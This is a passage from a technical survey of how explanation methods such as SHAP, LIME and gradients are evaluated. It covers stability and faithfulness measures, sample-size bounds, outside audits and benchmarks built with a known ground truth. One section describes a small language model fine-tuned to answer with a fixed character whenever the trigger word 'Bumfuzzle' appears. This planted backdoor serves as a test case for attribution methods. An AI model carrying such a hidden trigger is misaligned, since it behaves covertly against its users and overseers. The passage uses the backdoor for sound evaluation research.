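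If an evaluator retrains the model between runs, explanations can differ because of the retraining or because of the explanation method's own randomness. Hwang and colleagues separated the two by retraining the model with the SHAP settings fixed, then resampling SHAP's background data with the model fixed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on datasets of under 1,000 rows, while SHAP's randomness caused more on datasets of about 45,000 rows. More training data might therefore reduce disagreement on the small datasets, and more background samples might reduce it on the large ones.

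### Similar inputs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure continuity with a local Lipschitz estimate. It is the largest ratio between the change in the explanation and the change in the input:

L(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖.

Here E(x) is the explanation of input x, and the maximum covers all inputs x′ within a chosen distance of x. If two inputs are 0.1 apart and their attributions differ by 0.5, the ratio is 5. A lower value means a more stable explanation, but there is no ideal value, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use it only to compare methods. For categorical data, which can't change by tiny amounts, they compare only inputs in the dataset.

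Max-sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed alongside infidelity, is the largest change in the explanation within a distance r of the input. This change is not divided by the change in the input, so the same pair of inputs contributes 0.5. The ratio, by contrast, can grow without limit when an explanation jumps between two almost identical inputs. Conti and colleagues describe later metrics by Agarwal and colleagues, which use relative changes and can compare the change in the explanation with the change in the model's output or internal representation instead of the input.

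Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested seven explanation methods on tabular data, images of digits, and photographs, searching for the nearby input that changed each explanation most. Most of the methods were unstable, and LIME and SHAP tended to do worse than gradient-based methods. In one example, a network classified a photograph as a bull mastiff with a probability of 0.7308. A barely visible change to the photograph lowered the probability only to 0.7307, but the gradient heatmap looked very different.

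Such a search can miss the worst input, so the true maximum may be higher than the estimate. For LIME and sampled SHAP, the ratio also includes variation between runs. If LIME's attributions differ by 0.5 between runs on the same input, two inputs 0.1 apart will give a ratio of about 5 even if the model treats them identically, and two inputs 0.01 apart will give about 50. An evaluator should therefore measure the variation between runs first. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) does this for LIME and uses the result as a noise floor for judging other changes.

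### Why a stability score needs a faithfulness score

An explanation that never changes, such as (1, 2, 0) for every review, gets a perfect score on every measure of stability. It would fail a test of prediction consistency, which requires inputs with the same explanation to have the same prediction, but stability metrics don't measure this. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation is optimal for max-sensitivity, and Conti and colleagues show that a completely unfaithful method can get the best possible score on their measure.

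SHAP can replace its random background with a few typical rows, which it finds by grouping similar data points. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs. They then compared the top three features with those from a calculation that used the full background. For a decision tree on the large credit dataset, the difference exceeded their threshold in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random backgrounds. They don't call this an error, because a condensed background changes what SHAP calculates. But a user who reran the method and got the same answer each time would see no sign of the difference.

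The opposite mistake is to penalise an explanation for correctly describing an unstable model. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and returns 1 for incomes of at least 30,000 and 0 for lower ones. Two applicants with incomes of 29,950 and 30,050 are 0.1 apart when income is measured in thousands. If the baseline is an applicant with no income, the attribution to income must be 0 for the first applicant and 1 for the second to account for the model's outputs. The ratio of the change in attribution to the change in income is therefore 10. An explanation with a lower ratio would be wrong about at least one of the applicants.

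Comparing only inputs with the same prediction doesn't solve this. For example, a hypothetical model could rate a room's discomfort as the number of degrees between its temperature and 20°C. It would return 0.05 at both 19.95°C and 20.05°C. But the gradient would be -1 at the lower temperature, where warming the room reduces discomfort, and 1 at the higher one, where warming increases it. The gradient changes by 2 over a difference of 0.1°C, which gives a ratio of 20, even though both gradients are correct. The two nearly equal probabilities for the mastiff therefore don't prove that its heatmaps should have matched.

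Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that someone debugging a model may want to see its unstable behaviour. They argue that someone who also wants to understand what the model predicts needs explanations at least as stable as the model, and perhaps more stable. A more stable explanation may be useful, but it is less faithful to the model if it leaves out unstable behaviour.

An explanation's stability depends partly on the model. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves that if a model's output changes by at most L times the distance between nearby inputs, its exact SHAP attributions change by at most 2√d · L times that distance, where d is the number of features. With 16 features, this limit is 8L times the distance. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit for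 SmoothGrad that rises with the model's steepest gradient and falls as the method adds more noise to the input.

More noise therefore makes SmoothGrad steadier, and a moderate amount can also improve faithfulness. On images of digits, Yeh and colleagues found that SmoothGrad cut the max-sensitivity of plain gradients from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that the real conflict is between describing the model at one input and describing its average behaviour nearby. Near the lender's threshold, an averaged explanation would describe a gradual rise in the score that no applicant experiences.

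Ranking methods by stability alone can discard the better explanation. On ImageNet photographs, the explanation that Yeh and colleagues designed to minimise infidelity was more faithful than plain gradients (infidelity of 0.04 against 0.25) but less stable (max-sensitivity of 1.33 against 1.16). *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared three methods on models whose workings are known, and found LIME the least stable but the most accurate. Faithfulness scores can also miss changes in an explanation. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, LIME's attributions changed with the representation of the data, while the measure of how well LIME fitted the model stayed almost constant.

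Yeh and colleagues also prove that if an explanation changes much more sharply than the model around an input, its infidelity must be high somewhere nearby. An evaluator who finds a high ratio should therefore rule out variation between runs, then measure faithfulness at both inputs in the pair. If both explanations are faithful, the jump reflects a real change in the model's behavior, and the user should know about it. If either is unfaithful, the method has failed there, even if its average score is good.

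## How many cases a test needs

The 60-case calculation works when a single case can show that an explanation method has failed, but some failures appear only when an evaluator compares cases. If a method gives the same explanation for two photographs that the model labels differently, an evaluator can't see the problem from either photograph alone. Two groups of researchers have proved how many cases such comparisons need, and their results are closer to formal property testing than most work on explanations is. The number depends on how many different explanations the method gives in one result, and on how much of the data each explanation covers in the other.

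### Prediction consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two properties meant to capture faithfulness. Their example is a model that names the habitat in photographs. It labels one "savannah", and the explanation is "contains a zebra".

- Prediction consistency means that every other photograph with the explanation "contains a zebra" also gets the label "savannah".
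- Sufficiency means that every photograph with a zebra in it gets the label "savannah", even if its own explanation is something else, such as "contains a baobab tree".

Both are matters of degree. If f(x) is the model's prediction for input x and e(x) is the explanation, the scores at x are

prediction consistency = Pr[f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x)]

sufficiency = Pr[f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to x′].

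Here x′ is a random input from the data the evaluator cares about. Suppose 20 photographs contain a zebra, and the model labels 15 of them "savannah" and 5 "forest". If the method gives the zebra explanation to 10 of the savannah photographs and no others, each of those 10 has a prediction consistency of 1 but a sufficiency of 0.75. The method's overall score on each measure is its average over all inputs.

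Anchors explains a prediction with an if-then rule, and the rule's sufficiency is the share of inputs satisfying it that get the same prediction. Sufficiency is harder to define for feature attributions, because there is no way to tell whether the attributions (2, 1, -0.5) for one restaurant review also apply to another. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore measure only prediction consistency for methods such as SHAP and LIME.

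Prediction consistency, a limited form of faithfulness, measures how well somebody could recover the prediction from the explanation alone. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, describe a "tautological" explanation that only repeats the model's output. It would score 1 on both properties but give the reader no new information. A method that always swapped the attributions of "delicious" and "fair" would also have perfect prediction consistency, because its attributions would still add up to the restaurant model's score.

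### Estimating the scores from a sample

To estimate either score, Dasgupta and colleagues compare each case in a random sample with the others that share its explanation. They calculate

estimate = (1/n) × Σ (Aᵢ − 1) / (Nᵢ − 1),

where n is the number of cases, Nᵢ is the number with the same explanation as case i (including case i), and Aᵢ is the number of those that also have the same prediction. For sufficiency, Nᵢ counts the cases to which the explanation of case i applies. A case with nothing to compare it with counts as 0.

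Suppose a method explains a model's rating of each review by highlighting one word. In a sample of four reviews, it highlights "delicious" in three, which the model rates good, good and bad, and "fair" in the fourth. Each review's score is the fraction of the other reviews with the same highlighted word that have the same rating. The two good "delicious" reviews score 0.5 each, and the bad one scores 0. The "fair" review also scores 0 because no other review shares its highlighted word. The estimate is the average of the four scores, 0.25.

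Counting unmatched cases as 0 makes the estimate too low on average. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that

mean squared error ≤ 4/n + (Σ p(π) × exp(−(n − 1) × q(π)))².

The sum runs over all explanations π, where p(π) is the share of inputs that receive π and q(π) is the share to which π applies. For prediction consistency, these shares are equal. The first term covers chance variation between samples, and the second covers explanations that turn up too rarely to check.

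They derive a simpler rule from this. If a method can give k different explanations, the mean squared error is at most ε when

n ≥ k × (12/ε) × ln(3/ε).

For 64 explanations and a mean squared error of 0.1, this comes to 64 × 120 × 3.4, or about 26,000 cases. Doubling the number of explanations doubles the number of cases needed. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a mean squared error of 0.1 allows a typical error of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

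In practice, the estimates improved much faster than the simple rule implies. Dasgupta and colleagues used decision trees as both the model and the explanation, so the true scores were 1. Each leaf corresponds to one explanation. The estimate was accurate after very few cases with 64 leaves, but took 4,300 cases to reach 0.9 with 2,048 leaves. An estimate of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01, for which the simple rule would require about 14 million cases.

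Much of this gap comes from the simplification. In the original bound for prediction consistency, no explanation can add more than about 0.37/(n − 1) to the sum, because a rare explanation affects few inputs and a common one soon recurs. With 64 explanations, 100 cases are therefore enough to bring the mean squared error below 0.1. For a typical error of 0.05, the same calculation gives about 1,750 cases for 64 explanations and 16,000 for 2,048. Evaluators planning a test should use the original bound, since few could collect as many cases as the simple rule requires.

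### Explanations that hardly ever repeat

Dasgupta and colleagues also trained a simple linear model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and compared four ways of highlighting words. They used five samples of 1,000 reviews:

| What the method highlights | Prediction consistency | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| The words chosen by Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 |
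| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| All the words | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows are in the expected order, because the method in the top row can read the model's weights, Anchors can only query the model, and the first word of a review is close to a random choice. In the last row, the true scores are 1, since only a review with the same words could share the explanation, but the estimate is 0 because no explanation occurred twice in the sample. A low estimate can therefore mean either that the method is unfaithful or that the sample is too small to tell.

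SHAP has the same problem. Its attributions always add up to the model's output minus a constant, so two inputs with identical attributions must have identical outputs. This proves that SHAP has perfect prediction consistency. Yet on six datasets its estimated scores were between 0 and 0.03, because exact attributions almost never repeat. Dasgupta and colleagues then made the attributions coarser, either by rounding them down or by keeping only their signs:

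| Dataset | Exact | Two decimals | One decimal | Signs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Chess | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Medieval handwriting | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| Bank marketing | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Income | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Forest cover | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

These scores are for the rounded attributions, which the proof doesn't cover because they no longer add up exactly to the output. Dasgupta and colleagues encourage evaluators to try several kinds of rounding, since the best one varies by dataset. But evaluators should choose one before they see any scores, perhaps rounding to the precision that users will see.

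LIME lacks perfect prediction consistency even in theory. Dasgupta and colleagues built a model that returns one class when two features have the same sign and another when they don't. The model predicts different classes for (2.5, 0.5) and (-2.5, 0.5), but LIME gave both the same explanation, an attribution of 0.44 for the second feature and none for the first.

If a method never repeats an explanation, a random sample cannot determine its scores. For example, a model might answer yes to half of an infinite set of inputs and no to the other half. One explanation method gives every input its own explanation, so both of its scores are 1. Another pairs each yes input with a no input and gives both the same explanation, so its scores are 0.5. A finite random sample will almost certainly not contain both members of any pair, so the two methods will look identical. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude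 that no estimator can tell them apart. The evaluator would have to group similar explanations or, as with SHAP, prove something about how the method works.

The scores also depend on the population. When Dasgupta and colleagues divided the income data into two groups with different proportions of high earners, Anchors had the best prediction consistency in one group (0.93) and rounded SHAP in the other (0.89).

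### When full sufficiency is impossible

A low sufficiency score doesn't always mean the explanation method is flawed. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) considers methods that explain a prediction by picking out part of the input, such as a run of words. If a model rates the text "great" as positive and "not great" as negative, no run of words can be a sufficient explanation of the positive rating, because even the whole text "great" also appears in "not great".

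Weinbauer and colleagues prove that a fully sufficient method exists exactly when no complete input is a part that the method could select from another input with a different prediction. Tables with a fixed set of columns always meet this condition, because no complete row is part of another row. Texts and molecules often don't. Of the ten datasets they examined, which covered text, proteins and molecules, nine failed the condition. No method can reach a sufficiency of 1 on those nine for a model that fits the labels. In a dataset of enzymes, only 2.2% of the inputs caused the problem, but removing it would have meant relabelling 82% of the data. Weinbauer and colleagues also provide statistics that give an upper limit on any method's score on a dataset, so an evaluator can avoid setting a pass mark that no method could reach.

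An explanation can be sufficient for every case in a sample and fail on cases outside it. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) gives an example with two features, each 0 or 1. The model returns 1 when the features differ and 0 when they match. In a sample of only (0, 0) and (0, 1), "the second feature is 0" looks sufficient to explain the prediction 0. But the second feature is also 0 in (1, 0), for which the model returns 1.

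Checking an explanation against a sample is quick, since the time grows only in proportion to the sample's size. Checking it against every possible input is co-NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Amgoud and colleagues also prove that a method that works from a sample cannot meet three reasonable demands at once: always giving an explanation, leaving out every feature the sample shows to be unnecessary, and guaranteeing that explanations for different predictions never apply to the same input.

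### Audits by outsiders

Dasgupta and colleagues assume that the evaluator wants to know how good a method is. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider people who suspect that the explanations are made up. For instance, a company that uses a model to screen job applications might adjust its explanations to make its hiring look fair. The applicants, or an auditor acting for them, can pool their data, but they see only the inputs, decisions and explanations.

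In this framework, an explanation of input x consists of a region R around x and a simple rule g that is supposed to match the model inside R. For Anchors, the region is a box and the rule gives every input in it the same prediction. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat gradient explanations as a linear rule inside a small ball. They define three quantities:

- The local loss of an explanation is the share of inputs in its region for which the rule is wrong about the model: L(x) = Pr[g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R].
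- The explainability loss is the share of inputs whose explanations have a local loss of at least γ, a limit that the auditor chooses: L_γ = Pr[L(x) ≥ γ].
- The locality, λ, is the share of the data that falls in the smallest region. A smaller λ means that an explanation covers less of the data.

For an anchor, the local loss is 1 minus the sufficiency. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg count the explanations whose local loss exceeds a limit, because an average could hide a few terrible explanations among many good ones. The auditor needs enough cases that fall within the same region, but doesn't need two identical explanations.

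Their auditing procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the sample into two parts.
2. For each explanation in the first part, find the cases in the second part that fall inside its region.
3. If there are enough of them, calculate how often the rule disagrees with the model.
4. Report the share of the checked explanations whose local loss is above γ.

Regions with too few cases are left out of the final share, whereas Dasgupta and colleagues count unmatched cases as failures.

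The difficulty is getting enough cases into each region. To put 60 cases in a region that holds 1% of the data, an auditor needs about 6,000 cases in total. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, their procedure needs at most on the order of

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ × γ² × ε₁²)

cases. Here ε₂ is the error allowed in the reported share, and ε₁ is how far the auditor may blur the limit γ, as a fraction of γ.

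They also prove that no other procedure can do much better in the worst case. For any auditing procedure and almost any distribution of data, some model and explanation method will make the auditor's estimate inaccurate at least a third of the time if the sample has no more than

c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

cases, where ε is the larger of ε₁ and ε₂, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. When ε is small, both bounds grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, so regions half as large need about twice as many cases.

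Combining a little evidence from each of many regions may not get around this, as a simplified version of the proof shows. Suppose every explanation of one model is wrong in 10% of its region. For a second model, half of the explanations are perfect and the other half are wrong in 20% of their regions. With a limit of 15% on the error in each region, the explainability loss is 0 for the first model and 50% for the second. But an auditor who sees one case per region finds an error 10% of the time with either model, so can't distinguish them this way.

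Two cases per region would begin to help tell the two models apart, because both cases would be errors 1% of the time with the first model and 2% with the second. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct pairs of models that remain indistinguishable until some region contains many more than two cases, a number roughly proportional to 1/ε. They show that a sample smaller than their bound is unlikely to put that many cases in any one region.

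### How small the regions can be

Whether these bounds matter in practice depends on λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider d-dimensional data on three nested spheres, and a model that gives one label to the inner and outer spheres and the other to the middle one. They prove that if a method explains a point on the outer sphere with a linear rule that applies inside a ball, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of all the data.

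A large ball includes curved pieces of neighbouring spheres that a flat boundary can't separate. A ball small enough to avoid this covers a share of each sphere that shrinks exponentially as the number of features grows. With 10 features, it contains at most 1 in 19,683 data points, so an auditor would need about 1.2 million cases to get 60 inside it. With 30 features, the share is at most about 1 in 69 trillion.

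The example is artificial. With 10 features, the outer sphere's radius is only about 0.0003% larger than the middle sphere's, and the gap inside the middle sphere is even narrower. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that image explanations are also extremely local, because a linear rule that fits one photograph would rarely work on another. That is plausible, but they don't measure λ for any method on real data.

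They acknowledge that Anchors can be practical to audit on tables with few features. An example from Dasgupta and colleagues' income data supports this. With a low precision threshold, Anchors explained one person's predicted income with a rule that applied to 7,438 people in the test data, 95% of whom had the same prediction. With a higher threshold, its rule applied to 1,690 people, 98% of whom had the same prediction. Even 1,690 cases are plenty for a check.

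SHAP falls outside this framework because its attributions come with neither a region nor a local rule. Passing the audit is necessary for trust but not sufficient. An explanation whose region contains only the input has a local loss of 0 but explains nothing. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg add that a company could keep the loss low and still mislead people in other ways.

### What more access could change

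Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that a group of users can't guarantee that explanations are trustworthy when the regions are this small. They recommend an independent auditor with more access to the model, and possibly to its training data. An auditor who could run the model on new inputs could generate 60 cases inside a region, even if the region held very little of the data. But relying on artificial inputs would expose the audit to the same kind of attack that fools LIME and SHAP.

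Access to the model doesn't remove the need for real data either. Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Conditional Averages*, study how to estimate the average prediction in the region around each input, which is what an audit of Anchors requires. Their bounds depend on sets of inputs that are separate from one another, meaning that none lies in another's region. They use two numbers:

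- α₁ is the size of the largest separate set for which every combination of predictions is possible, given what the auditor knows about the model.
- α₂ is the size of the largest separate set in which every input's region contains an input with the opposite prediction.

The task is possible for every distribution of data only if α₁ and α₂ are both finite. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of cases grows in proportion to (α₁ + α₂)/ε, where ε is the allowed mean squared error. For an auditor who knows the model completely, α₁ is 0, but α₂ can still be large or infinite. Such an auditor still needs data to learn how common each kind of input is. Bressan and colleagues leave open how to extend these bounds to explanations with more complicated rules, such as linear ones.

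Cryptography offers a different check that doesn't reveal the model. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) object that comparing many explanations puts the whole burden on customers, who usually see only their own. In their system, a bank first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights but keeps them secret. With each decision, the bank supplies a zero-knowledge proof that it ran LIME correctly on that same model. Both the bank and the customer contribute to LIME's random numbers, so the bank can't pick a convenient sample. For neural networks and standard LIME, the bank took at most 1.5 minutes to generate a proof, and the customer took 0.12 seconds to check it.

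This prevents a bank from inventing an explanation or using a different model to produce it. It doesn't show that LIME's explanation is faithful. A bank could commit to a model designed to fool LIME, and its proofs would still be valid.

Even a correct explanation may reveal little about a complex model. Günther and colleagues start with all the functions the model might be, given what the reader already knows. They keep the functions that match the prediction, then narrow these to the ones that also match the explanation. They count the explanation as informative only if this second step makes the set less complex, as measured by how well its functions can fit random labels.

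By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because a very slight bend near the input can change such a function's gradient there and leave the rest of the function unchanged. SHAP and Anchors are uninformative for decision trees in general, but informative for shallow ones. These results depend on what the reader already knows about the model. A reader with good reason to believe that a model changes smoothly can learn something from its gradient.

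Günther and colleagues therefore suggest that developers disclose how simple or smooth the model is, or state the region in which an explanation holds. An outside auditor would still have to check either claim. If the developer states a region, the number of cases needed to check it would again depend on how much of the data the region covers.

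## Tests built so that the right explanation is known

A researcher who builds a model to behave in a specific way can work out the right explanation, called the ground truth, from the model's construction, whereas an outside auditor has to infer it from samples. The researcher then runs an explanation method on the model and measures how far the result is from the ground truth.

In the restaurant model, deleting the scoring words one at a time from the example review gives a ground truth of (2, 1, -0.5). The usual measure of distance is the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the attributions and the ground truth. Explanation B, (1, 2, 0), has an error of (1 + 1 + 0.25)/3 = 0.75, and explanation A has an error of 0.

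### Hand-built models, synthetic data and planted shortcuts

Researchers have three main ways to obtain a ground truth:

- They can set a model's weights by hand so that it computes a chosen function exactly.
- They can generate synthetic data from a chosen rule and train an ordinary model on the data. The rule then supplies the expected explanation.
- They can plant a shortcut in real data, such as a hospital's tag that appears only on X-rays of one class. If the trained model relies on the tag, a faithful explanation should highlight it.

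Some projects combine synthetic and partly synthetic data. *EXACT* (2024), a platform for comparing explanation methods, was planned to start with two synthetic image collections and a partly synthetic one based on MRI scans.

Only hand-built models guarantee that the ground truth is right, because a trained model may not follow the rule that generated its data. It may have learned the rule badly or found a different rule that fits equally well, like the restaurant model that rewards "food" instead of "delicious". An evaluator who expects "delicious" will then mark a correct explanation as wrong. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) compared five methods on synthetic data and found that correlation between features affected explanation quality more than the choice of method did. Part of that effect may come from the models, since correlated features let a model fit the data in several ways.

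A trained model can also match the rule on the data and differ from it elsewhere. Lee and Wong trained networks to compute the logical AND of several inputs, coded as 1 for true and -1 for false. The networks had an error of only 0.001, but Integrated Gradients' explanations of them had an error of 0.044, compared with 0.000 for a hand-built network for the same task. This is probably because Integrated Gradients relies on inputs with values between -1 and 1. The training data contain no such inputs, so they don't determine the networks' outputs for them.

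### XAI-Units

Lee and Wong's benchmark, XAI-Units, treats each pair of a dataset and a model as a unit test of one kind of behaviour. Most pairs consist of a table of numbers and a hand-built network, and the benchmark also provides networks trained on the same data for comparison. Lee and Wong took the explanation methods from Captum, a software library for explaining neural networks (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021). They tested each method on 1,000 inputs and repeated the experiment with five sets of models.

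For the simplest models, the ground truth for feature i is the change in the output when the evaluator sets that feature to 0:

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i set to 0).

Lee and Wong remove features in a fixed order when the features affect one another. They found no suitable ground truth for a few models, so they measured infidelity or max-sensitivity for those instead.

When the model only computed a weighted sum, nearly every method had an error of 0.000. Larger differences appeared in three other tests:

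- In the conflicting-features test, each ordinary feature has a partner that can cancel its effect. For example, a normal temperature is usually reassuring, but not if the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever.
- In the interaction test, the partner changes the feature's weight.
- In the zero-value test, a value of 0 carries information, as a heart rate of 0 does.

The errors were as follows:

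| Method | Conflict, hand-built | Conflict, trained | Interaction, hand-built | Zero value, hand-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.000 |
| LIME, dropping weak features | 0.092 | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.004 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Input × gradient | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 11.899 |
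| LIME, keeping all features | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.000 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.000 |

Suppose a feature would add 3 to the output but its partner cancels this. The benchmark's ground truth is 3 for the feature and -3 for the partner. In the hand-built network, the cancellation makes the gradients zero, so the three gradient-based methods give both features 0. Shapley sampling adds features in random orders, and in about half of them the feature comes before its partner, so its effect of 3 is counted.

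Lee and Wong suggest that KernelSHAP does badly because it fits a linear model to a function that isn't linear. This can't be the whole explanation, because KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling estimate the same values, so their results should match if they use enough samples. The models in this test have 20 features. If Lee and Wong kept Captum's default of 25 samples, that may have been too few, as Müller and colleagues found for 30 features.

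The zero-value test has a different problem. It found a real weakness in input × gradient, but not the one that Lee and Wong describe. They built the test to expose the fact that input × gradient always gives a feature with a value of 0 an attribution of 0. The formula for the ground truth also gives such a feature 0, because setting a feature to 0 changes nothing if it is already 0. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 does the same, and its error was 0.000. The large error of input × gradient, 11.899, must therefore come from features with other values, probably because the gradient measures only the slope at the current value and misses the jump in the output near 0.

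### A language model with a trigger word

For text, Lee and Wong trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to answer with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". The right explanation of that answer is the trigger word. They made two versions, and both responded to the trigger every time. They trained one version, which they call deterministic, more aggressively than the other. It solved only 8% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the milder version solved about half, as the original model did.

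The score is roughly the share of the attribution that falls on the trigger word:

| Method | Milder version | Deterministic version |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | -0.006 | 0.040 |

Feature ablation had an advantage because it removes one word at a time and records the effect, which is also how an evaluator would establish that the trigger word matters. Integrated Gradients probably did badly because it evaluates the model at points between one word and another, which don't correspond to any real text.

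The methods ranked in the same order on both versions, but their low scores on the milder one are hard to interpret. Every method may have failed, or the other words in the prompt may also have influenced how likely the model was to give its trained answer. Lee and Wong can't rule out the second possibility, because the model's behaviour came from training.

Their image tests have the same ambiguity. They trained networks to recognise shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. When every object appeared equally often on every background, more than 90% of the attribution fell on the object for a convolutional network, which processes an image by combining small neighbouring areas. The figure was about 70% for a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. Lee and Wong suspect that the transformer used more of the background, but the test can't confirm this.

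### A fault in Captum

One hand-built model exposed a fault in the software. A model that chooses among several classes usually computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula. Lee and Wong's model includes features that add the same amount to every logit. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, so these features should get attributions of 0. The test's error is the average squared attribution that a method gives them.

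Captum's version of DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9, with a standard deviation of 80.5 across the five models. Every other method had an error of 0.000.

Lee and Wong traced the fault to a step called normalisation. The paper that introduced DeepLIFT recommends explaining the logits instead of the probabilities, then normalising the contributions. Normalising subtracts a feature's average contribution across all the classes from its contribution to the class in question. A feature that adds 3 to every logit then gets 3 − 3 = 0. The instructions for Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT*, the original software, give the same reason for the step. Captum normalised when a user asked it to explain the probabilities, but not when they chose the logits.

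| What DeepLIFT explained | Normalisation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities (Captum's default) | Yes | 62.9 |
| Logits | No | 0.991 |
| Logits | Yes | 0.000 |

A developer who checked only a few examples from ordinary networks trained for the same task could easily have missed this fault. The faulty version had an error of only 0.002 on those networks, about the same as the other methods. The small error also suggests that the fault had little effect on such networks, though Lee and Wong tested only one kind.

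### Compare-xAI

An earlier suite, *Compare-xAI* (Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2022), avoids exact ground truths. It collects 22 tests from other papers and runs them on more than 16 methods. Each test consists of a dataset, a model and an assertion about the explanation. In one, the model returns 80 if a patient has both a cough and a fever, and 0 otherwise. The assertion is that the two symptoms are equally important, so a method passes whether it gives each of them 40 or 80. In another, the model adds 10 if the patient has a cough, and the assertion is that the cough matters more than the fever.

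Belaid and colleagues ran each method once with its default settings, because they believe many data scientists use the methods this way. No method passed every test. The median method failed 17.6% of its tests and partly failed another 38.7%.

One test uses the attack on LIME and SHAP described earlier, on a model that relies on race. A method gets the full score if it still ranks race first. Random explanations scored 50%, compared with 11.1% for KernelSHAP and 0 for LIME, because the attack doesn't affect explanations that don't depend on the model. Random explanations scored only 12.9% on the tests of faithfulness, so the attack test is informative only alongside those tests.

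Belaid and colleagues also average the results in five categories into one overall score. LIME came first with 82.0%, ahead of KernelSHAP with 79.3%. However, LIME's category scores were 89.0, 0, 99.7, 98.5 and 40.9, which average 65.6. The published figure leaves out the 0. The same is true of the other two methods with a 0, so the calculation seems to have treated complete failures as missing results. Belaid and colleagues describe the scores as a demonstration and not a final ranking, but a reader who chose by the overall score would have picked a method that failed the attack test completely.

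### Planting a shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations would help an engineer notice that a model had learned a shortcut. They took X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to images in a single class. In the hand X-rays, for instance, every training image of a child before puberty had the tag.

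They then checked that the model had learned the shortcut. They took untagged images that the model had assigned to other classes, added the tag, and counted how often the prediction changed to pre-puberty. A model counted as relying on the signal if this happened more than 85% of the time. A "normal" model had to stay below 10% for every signal and class. This check has an advantage over using synthetic data alone because it tests the trained model's behaviour directly.

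To score a heatmap, Adebayo and colleagues compared it with one that marks only the planted signal, using the image-similarity index SSIM, on which identical images score 1:

| Method | Hand, tag used | Hand, tag ignored | Hand, blur used | Dog, tag used | Dog, tag ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
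| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the model used it, but they also did so to a large extent when the model ignored it. For dogs, plain gradients matched the tag slightly better when the model ignored it than when the model used it. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could not safely conclude that the model relied on it. Guided Backprop produced the strongest false alarms, though it would have looked like the best method if Adebayo and colleagues had tested only models that used the tag. None of the methods clearly revealed the blur.

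The scores need some caution because the check shows that the tag can change the prediction but doesn't rule out that the model uses other features too. A faithful heatmap might therefore mark some bone and score below 1. The false alarms are stronger evidence of a faulty heatmap, since a normal model should give the tag little importance.

Adebayo and colleagues also considered an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. For three of the methods, heatmaps from normal models and from models that used the tag had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 on hand X-rays, which is weak on the researchers' scale. So the heatmaps differed, but heatmaps often differ between separately trained networks, and an engineer usually has no normal model to compare with.

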